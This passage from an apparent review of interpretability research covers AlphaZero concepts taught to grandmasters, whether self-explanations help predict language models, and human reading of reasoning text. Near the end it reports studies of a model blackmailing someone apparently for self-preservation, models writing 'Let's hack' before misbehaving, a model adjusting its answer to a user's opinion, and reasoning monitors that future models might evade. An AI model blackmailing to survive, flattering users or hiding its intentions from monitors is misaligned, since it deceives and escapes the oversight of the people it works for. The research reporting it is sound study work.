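Suppose the layer had only three units, with activations (4, 2, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2, 3) on the worse one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 4 and 1, so it separates the lines using a single unit. But (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −3. To narrow down the possible directions, Schut and colleagues added more worse lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

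### Which concepts can anyone learn?

A direction found this way may fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, could learn the concept from it. They collected positions that exemplify the concept, called prototypes, and chose as the student the latest saved version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the finished program's choices on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

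This teachability filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that passed, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

The next filter removed concepts that people probably know already. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from patterns in the network's activations, once using AlphaZero's games and once using human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

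This measures novelty only indirectly. A plan may be rare in human games because people don't know it, or because they know it and dislike it. Some independent evidence suggests that strong chess networks represent the game in unfamiliar ways. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.

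### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four players were current or former holders of world championship titles. Each got three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and worked through three rounds:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, with a position as the puzzle and AlphaZero's move as the solution.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again, now with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
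3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The longer first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that the players worked at home, with two hours for each round of solving and one hour for studying. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together, so they had to work out the ideas from the moves alone. The right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

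| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16, so the two versions differ by one puzzle. This doesn't change the overall result.

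Chance explains some of the rest. The first player, who started at zero and could not have done worse, accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. The other three players went from 33% to 49%. The puzzles after training were different from those before. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could have been easier by luck.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but its standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and changes that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

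### A concept learned and a concept missed

One player improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that the researchers tentatively describe as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3.

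The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The player, who had missed this puzzle too, called the sacrifice "not natural".

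Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say what these two plans have in common. The player may have learned one idea that is hard to put into words, several separate ideas, or just a greater willingness to consider ugly moves.

The 2023 version also describes a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, in which AlphaZero favors space (room for its pieces) over material (the pieces themselves). Chess players learn early to count material, so this concept may have been hard to learn because it contradicts what people expect, as with the AI whose high confidence meant it was probably wrong. But each round had only four puzzles, so a player could have learned something without scoring higher.

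### Learning chess or learning AlphaZero?

Players scored by choosing the same move as AlphaZero, which makes this a kind of forward simulation. But Schut and colleagues asked the players which move they would play themselves. Anyone who gets better at chess will agree with AlphaZero more often, even without learning anything about AlphaZero in particular.

Because AlphaZero's move always counts as the right one, the score doesn't separate skill at chess from knowledge of AlphaZero. Hase and Bansal could separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model by choosing reviews that their classifier got wrong. A similar chess test would need positions in which AlphaZero makes mistakes, or in which several moves are equally good and AlphaZero consistently plays one kind.

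The score can also understate how well players know AlphaZero. Some players named AlphaZero's move but rejected it because they thought their own was better. In one position AlphaZero played g4, a pawn move that leads to a draw. A grandmaster understood the choice but considered it wrong in practice. AlphaZero looks for the objectively best move, while a person may prefer one that gives a tired or weaker opponent more chances to go wrong. A player who predicted AlphaZero perfectly could therefore lose points by honestly giving the move they preferred. Asking players for both their own move and the one they expected from AlphaZero would have taken little extra effort and shown how much the two differ.

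The study had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same hour on other AlphaZero games, which would have shown whether the selected concepts mattered or whether any exposure to AlphaZero helps. A control group would also help address Schut and colleagues' concern that the solutions primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway, but a player who sees a dozen solutions still learns what kind of puzzle the researchers choose.

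The experiment with student networks did include this control. Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the selection helped. But they also improved more when tested on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes also teach a good deal of general chess, as they may do for people.

### Learning from machines in other tasks

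A larger experiment with a control group supports the idea that people can learn a machine's strategy by watching it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 online participants make ten moves around a map of 12 linked locations, where each link won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points, which opened up links worth 400 each. People dislike losses, and of the 600 participants who had no machine to learn from, directly or indirectly, only one found it. A small neural network found it after about five minutes of training.

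The participants formed chains of five generations, and each person after the first generation chose someone from the previous generation to copy. In half of the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 400 points more per map than their counterparts in the all-human chains, and their moves matched the machines' more often, although every map was new to them. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 chains that began with machines. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of the people in these chains could state it in writing.

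The experiment also shows why matching a machine's moves is weak evidence of understanding the machine. Only one person discovered the strategy alone, and four others in the same chain then learned it. These five also made moves more like the machines', which they had never seen, because they had reached the same solution to the same problem.

The strategy was easy to copy once someone had found it, because the researchers designed the task that way. In pilot experiments, people failed to learn strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. Most of AlphaZero's knowledge may be more like those strategies, since even the student networks could learn few concepts.

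Doctors have learned a concept from a network too. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) grouped the image patches that their network treated as similar and examined the group with the highest predicted risk, which showed small clusters of tumor cells next to fat tissue. According to a later review, *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, pathologists could learn to recognize this feature. It should help them guess which patients the network will rate as high-risk, though recognizing the feature is a different task from predicting the rating.

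Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyzes professional games from 1980 to 2026, measuring how strongly the outcomes of situations in different parts of the board depended on one another. Since AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, players have kept more of these situations unresolved, and their games now resemble those of strong programs in this respect. Learning from programs is a likely cause, but it can't be the only one, because the rise began around 2008, when programs were much weaker. These players, too, were trying to win, not to predict a program.

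Grandmasters might learn more from better teaching than from an hour with unexplained moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Hewitt, Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that talks with a player, works out what the player already understands and designs puzzles to match. But putting concepts like AlphaZero's into words is difficult even for recent language models.

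In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed models four positions that followed a chess engine's best move and four that followed a weaker one, then asked for ideas that distinguish the two groups. The models often gave superficial details. One answer, that Black has a pawn on d6, fit the examples but was also true of a similar position in which the advantage had disappeared. A grandmaster who studies four puzzles per concept could make the same mistake.

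Press and Golubev got better results by first having the models build a set of general chess ideas and test them on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the improved kind 59.9% of the time, though the margin of error includes an even split. The players only judged the explanations and did not try to use them to find or predict moves.

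## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in plain English, and an explanation could help people predict a model's answers to related questions even if it doesn't describe what actually produced the original answer. In the most direct test on people so far, explanations helped very little. People predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions correctly 61.4% of the time before reading its explanations and 63.4% afterwards, but they became much more confident.

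For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge and reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Later they predicted again after seeing the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Both times they chose yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided.

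There were seven kinds of follow-up question. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four changed the original question in a particular way:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes an assumption ("If ...") | 36% | 40% |
| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
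| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and so could the overall gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700.

How well people predicted the model depended far more on the kind of question than on the explanation. A model often gives the same answer after a small edit to the question, so people who expect this will usually be right. Several participants wrote that the explanation only confirmed what they already thought.

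Follow-ups that changed an assumption were much harder, and people did worse than chance on them. One original question asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up asked the same about Oscars modified to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4 had explained its first answer by objecting to the shape and weight of the Oscars and to using an acting award as a target. The follow-up removes only the first objection, so the explanation doesn't show whether GPT-4 would change its answer.

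Explanations were most useful when they included a general point that also answered the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation included the fact that school lunch programs in the US give free or cheaper meals to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch.

### Why did confidence rise so much?

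Average confidence went from 3.21, close to "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose by two points.

An explanation that agrees with someone's first guess makes them more confident in that guess without changing it. Their accuracy therefore doesn't improve, and if the guess was wrong, their added confidence is misplaced.

Some explanations also led people to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's next answer.

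Part of the rise in confidence could come from seeing each question a second time, a problem that Colin and colleagues also raised about Hase and Bansal's tests. The instructions may have contributed too. They told people to choose the lowest rating if they had nothing to go on, and an explanation always gave them something. They also described the text as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although it explained the answer to the original one, so anyone who took that literally had good reason to feel sure. A group that saw every question twice without explanations would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition.

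Even so, the result fits Hase and Bansal's finding that people's ratings of an explanation were a poor indicator of whether it helped them predict the model's behavior.

### Inferring the next answer

The method goes back to Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They were the first to run counterfactual tests on explanations that a language model writes freely, and they did it in four steps:

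1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same two models whose explanations are being tested, write related questions, ten for each StrategyQA explanation.
3. People read the explanation and infer what the model will answer to each related question. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, they say so, and the question is left out.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers count how often people were right.

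The result is the explanation's precision:

precision = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ **1**[*h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)]

Here *C* is the set of related questions for which people could infer an answer, and |*C*| is the number of questions in it. For each question *x* in *C*, *h*(*x*) is the answer people inferred and *o*(*x*) is the model's actual answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

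In one example, the original question is whether a monkey would outlive a human being on average. The model says no, and explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Suppose the related questions are these (only the last is from the paper):

- Do most monkeys live past 50?
- Would a human who gets a newborn monkey at 20 probably outlive it?
- Is 30 a typical age for a monkey to reach?
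- Can turtles outlive sharks?

From the explanation, people would infer "no", "yes" and "no" for the first three. If the model answers "no", "yes" and "yes", two of the three inferences match and the precision is 2/3.

The people doing the task disagreed about the turtle question. Some thought they could infer an answer, because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of a turtle or a shark.

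To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told people to infer an answer only if it followed from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should infer that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can, since pigs are omnivores, even though the claim is absurd. This rule probably excludes the turtle question, because few people know how long sharks live.

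The scores are now mainly of historical interest. On StrategyQA, the precision of GPT-3.5's explanations was about 77%. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. These figures also lack a baseline without explanations. Hong and Roth later measured one.

A more lasting finding is that how good an explanation seems has little to do with how well it helps people predict the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues had people rate how factually correct and logical each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

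Later work found a similar gap in a different task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer should change. Larger models were better at finding edits that worked. One prompting method produced smaller edits, closer to the ones people would choose, but these edits changed the models' answers less reliably.

### Better results with language models as predictors

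The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, then judge a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. Five language models had to predict what the model would decide about the second patient, and no people took part.

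Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 out of a possible 27.5 points, or about 35%. This normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

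Some details make the result less encouraging for people. Better predictors gained less from the explanations. The weakest of the five went from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the gain also came from correcting a tendency to predict that a model's decision would change when it stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved this error in three predictors and reduced it in the other two. People may not have this tendency, since in Hong and Roth's study they did best on small edits, where predicting the same answer usually works.

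Finally, a predictor gets most of the gain from any sensible argument for the model's answer, even one the model didn't write. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in all five families the substitute explanations kept at least 88% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that isn't available from outside, and they may be right.

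For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases. For some smaller models, the explanations made predictions of moral choices worse.

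### What kind of explanation helps?

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, again with a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the predictor. GPT-5-mini saw how three small models answered one question about a passage, then predicted how each would answer a second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly right predictions.

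| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The model's explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |

The researchers found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer changed. They then presented the sentence or word to the predictor in a fixed template. When another language model rewrote this information in more natural English, the gain was only about two points, so the fluent wording didn't make up for whatever the rewriting lost.

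In the June study, reasoning text helped prediction more than later explanations did, whereas the January study had found no such advantage with its own model predictors. The task may explain the difference. Both questions in the June study were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could contain facts that answer the other. This information is useful but mostly about the passage rather than the model. For example, one model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.

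Reasoning text from Llama 3 improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama 3 itself by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about Llama 3 in particular.

Explanations look less useful for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model search thousands of real prompts for odd responses and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. With two parameters renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. The predictor's task was to forecast whether a given edit would change the behavior.

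Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain such behavior in their own words. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effect of new edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific changes that often did not matter. The study also found no evidence of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. After two small models were trained on the same records of how one of them behaved, that model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. The two studies test self-knowledge in different ways, so both results could be right.

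### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Nearly all the favorable results come from language models predicting other language models. Researchers use models as predictors because they are cheap and can make thousands of predictions. Models would be a good substitute for people if the same explanations helped both.

Chen and colleagues found some support for it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people agreed at 0.50 on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49. But these people had passed an exam on the rules and were deciding what followed from a text. That task is close to a reading comprehension test, on which a careful person and a good language model should usually agree.

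Hong and Roth gave people more freedom, and agreement between people and model predictors was much lower. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak predictor, made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guesses would agree 50% of the time in a yes/no task. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, did no better, agreeing with people about 57% of the time on average.

The model predictors also appeared to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and about 31 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Much of this gain comes from the scoring, because the models, unlike people, could decline to guess. Declining counted as a wrong answer, and explanations made the models decline less often.

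On the follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1's score rose from 49% to 69% when it read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. But it also guessed on more of the questions, 80% instead of 59%, and its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 83% to 87%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to guess, its score would have risen from about 69% to 79%, which is still a gain of ten points. People's accuracy on this kind of question fell by two points.

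So a language model may extract information that people overlook in an explanation. Using a model is a reasonable way to check whether an explanation contains the information, but a poor way to estimate how much people will learn from it.

### Training a model to be predictable

If explanations contain too little useful information, developers could train models to include more. Hase and Potts (2026) do this for reasoning text in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method rewards a model when its reasoning allows a second language model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answer to a changed question.

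In the main version, the change is a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with the hint and the same question without it.
2. The simulator reads the reasoning from the version with the hint and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly whether the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
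4. The researchers train the model to produce the reasoning that worked and to avoid the reasoning that didn't.

The process repeats for up to six rounds, with each new round starting from the model trained in the previous one. The training only rewards the model for making the influence of hints clear, and doesn't discourage it from following them.

In one test question, a user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no and didn't mention the user's opinion as an influence. After training, it first gave reasons for answering yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. A reader can tell from this second response that the model would probably have answered yes if the user hadn't given an opinion.

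Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a planted hint changed the model's answer on one set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four sets of questions, a score that combines detections and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. Telling a model about the test in its instructions worked much less well than training.

On more varied follow-up questions, the gain was only about two points. Hase and Potts made these questions hard by keeping only those for which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer. On two of the four sets, all of the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, which let the simulator predict them better even without reading the reasoning.

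Training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The combined score for these hints rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer. Training on planted hints didn't improve prediction on the varied questions either. The method seems to teach a model to report a certain kind of influence, which is valuable, but it doesn't make the model's behavior predictable in general.

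### Testing the benefit on people

Hase and Potts used only language models as simulators. Their donut example suggests that people would benefit too, since the admission is in plain English. But training against a simulator might produce wording that helps the simulator more than it helps people, and people may misread reasoning text.

An experiment could settle this by having separate groups of people predict the same model's answers to the same follow-up questions. One group would see no explanations, another would see explanations from before the training, and a third would see explanations from after it. Since training can also change a model's answers, the researchers would have to choose questions that it answers the same way before and after. A fourth group would read explanations by a different model that gave the same answers. If that group did just as well, people would be learning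 about the subject rather than the model.

Such a study would need to be much larger than the one with 28 volunteers. Each group would have to make about 1,500 predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 66%, and more if some people are consistently better than others. The model would also need to change its answer on half the questions, as in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test.

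None of these studies trained people using both explanations and feedback. Hong and Roth had participants write down their reasons but don't report telling them after each prediction whether it was right. With fifty rounds of feedback, as in the experiment with Vicki, people might learn which parts of an explanation to rely on. Their confidence might also come closer to their accuracy, as it did for the Czech readers who learned to recognize AI-generated text.

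## Reading a model's reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can shape the answer, because the model takes in everything it has written so far each time it adds a word. Although the text reads like a person thinking aloud, people are bad at seeing how one thought led to the next, at least without training. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 graduates which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The graduates were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

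### Removing one sentence at a time

To find out what a sentence depends on, Levy and colleagues delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and let the model write the target sentence again. If the new version means something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence:

*s*ᵢ → *s*ₜ if and only if *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the problem, *s*ₜ is the target, *s*ᵢ is the deleted sentence, and *M*(…) is the sentence the model writes next. The sign ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. The test can't cover the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again.

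The researchers used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The same text then always leads to the same continuation, so any change must come from the deletion. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. Its reasoning begins with six sentences, four of which are possible answers for the participant:

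1. (A) James is doing sprints.
2. (B) The numbers from the problem, including the 60 meters.
3. The goal is the weekly total.
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) The first thing to do is to understand the components.
6. He does three sprints per session, three times a week.

The target is the next sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it contains that fact. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". The model still writes the target when B is removed, presumably because the problem also gives the distance.

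### What 80 graduates could see

The participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They spent about an hour on 50 questions like this one and could earn bonuses for high scores. The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school math problems that both could solve. Each question had one right answer. It also included a hint, which was the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion.

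| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| All participants, on average | 29.0% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Questions on DeepSeek-R1's text | 37.8% |
| Questions on Qwen3-32B's text | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, where at least half the participants agreed | 40% |

With 4,000 answers, the average is reliably but only slightly above chance. People did no better if they had a science or engineering background, had a higher degree, used AI frequently or already knew about reasoning text. Taking longer over a question didn't help either. Scores varied a little more than luck alone would explain, so some people may have been slightly better at the task.

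At least half the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was right on 10 of them. (The paper's abstract reports 42% accuracy, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Someone guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so even the shared answers were not clearly better than chance.

People scored well below chance on Qwen3-32B's text, so something in it drew them to the wrong sentences. But each model had only about 25 questions, so the gap between the two scores may come from the particular questions used.

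People did better when one sentence supplied a number that the next one used. Most recognized that a plan to calculate 25% of 16 depended on the sentence that gave 16 as the number of students remaining. They did badly when the important sentence looked like filler. In a problem about discounted glasses, the right answer for the target sentence "Wait, is that right?" was "Okay, let's see," but people most often chose the calculation of the discount.

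### Could people learn to do this?

Levy and colleagues measured untrained intuition, so their evidence doesn't justify their description of the low scores as "a fundamental limitation". Accuracy didn't rise significantly over the 50 questions, but the paper describes no feedback, so participants had no way to find out that sentences like "Okay, let's see" can matter. People who predicted Vicki's exact answers without feedback also did badly, and feedback more than doubled their score.

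The finding that AI experience made no difference is only weak evidence that training wouldn't help, for a similar reason. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they looked at reasoning text sometimes or often, but reading it that way never shows them which sentence the model depended on.

There is probably a pattern to learn. In three of the examples that Levy and colleagues print, including the sprint problem, the right answer is a phrase that organizes the work or simply begins it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found a similar pattern on harder math with a different measure. They had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from each sentence, and compared the final answers with those it reached after writing a sentence with a different meaning at that point. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed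 the final answer more than calculations did. A calculation often follows automatically from an earlier plan, so the reasoning could have gone another way when the model wrote the plan.

However, the pattern depends on the measure. When the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A person trained on one measure might have to start again on the other.

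No published study seems to have trained people on such a test. *ReTrace* (2025) gave readers diagrams of the reasoning text to help them as they read, but it didn't train them. The closest thing to training comes from studies where the readers are language models.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models continue their math solutions 50 times from each step. They counted a step as decisive if it clearly shifted the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were decisive. In one solution, a step beginning "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect. A later step, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

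Language models were poor at finding decisive steps without training for the task. After training on thousands of labeled steps, the better ones did well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were decisive, about the highest share possible given the noise in the labels. On correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were. Part of the success on wrong solutions may come from an easy cue, since they often go wrong at the sentence that states the final answer.

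Some information about which reasoning steps matter may not be in the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to distinguish the steps a solution needed from those it didn't. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Small classifiers trained on the activations of the model doing the reasoning reached 80% or more. Classifiers trained only on the text fell in between, so training helps a reader of the text, but probably not enough to match someone who can see the activations.

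### What the removal test leaves out

A sentence can matter without passing the test. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one leaves the other, so the target appears to depend on neither. This happens in the sprint problem, where the 60 meters appear in both the problem statement and sentence B.

Deterministic decoding adds another distortion. Suppose the model is choosing between two sentences and gives the first a probability of 90%. If a deletion lowers that to 55%, the model still writes the first sentence, and the test shows no dependence. In another case, a deletion might lower the first sentence's probability from 51% to 49%. The model then writes the other sentence, and the test shows a dependence even though the probability barely changed. Some of the answers the test counts as correct may therefore be near-ties that no reader could have identified.

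Models also tend to restate an idea after someone deletes it from their reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore deleted an idea each time it reappeared, until it stopped coming back. Plans were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects. A test that deletes one sentence and looks only at the next target would miss much of this.

The use of easy math problems also affects what the removal test measures. Du and colleagues found that solutions to easy problems were less likely to contain any decisive step, because the model would usually reach the same answer whatever it wrote. When the answer is nearly certain from the start, the test mostly measures what affects the wording and order of the sentences.

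A person can fail this test and still predict the model well. Anyone who reads the first six sentences about James can predict that the model will answer 540 meters, even without knowing why it mentioned the 60 meters at that point.

The same may be true of more worrying behavior. Macar and colleagues also studied an invented scenario in which a model blackmails someone, apparently to preserve itself. Statements in the reasoning text such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model went through with the blackmail. Sentences that planned it had a larger effect. A reader who attributed the blackmail to a wish to survive would probably be wrong, but could still tell from the plan what the model was about to do.

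### Partial evidence

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reasoning text is worth reading even though it is incomplete. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word. If a task is hard enough to take more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, so the text must contain information that the model uses. Because models learn from human writing, they mostly seem to use words in their usual sense. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

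Those who make this argument acknowledge that the text may leave out other reasoning that matters, that some harmful actions take little reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide their intentions. Harmless-looking text is therefore much weaker evidence than an openly stated bad plan.

The critics agree that the text works as a kind of memory, but doubt that its plain English meaning shows how the model uses it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each loss. That person might write down results without the calculations behind them, or use private abbreviations. The person would need the board to solve the problem, but an observer could still misread it.

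The evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the reasoning text that five models wrote for hard problems they solved. It rated the text as at least 97% understandable and as containing at least 95% of the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. No people tried to follow the text, so the result shows only that another language model rated it as clear.

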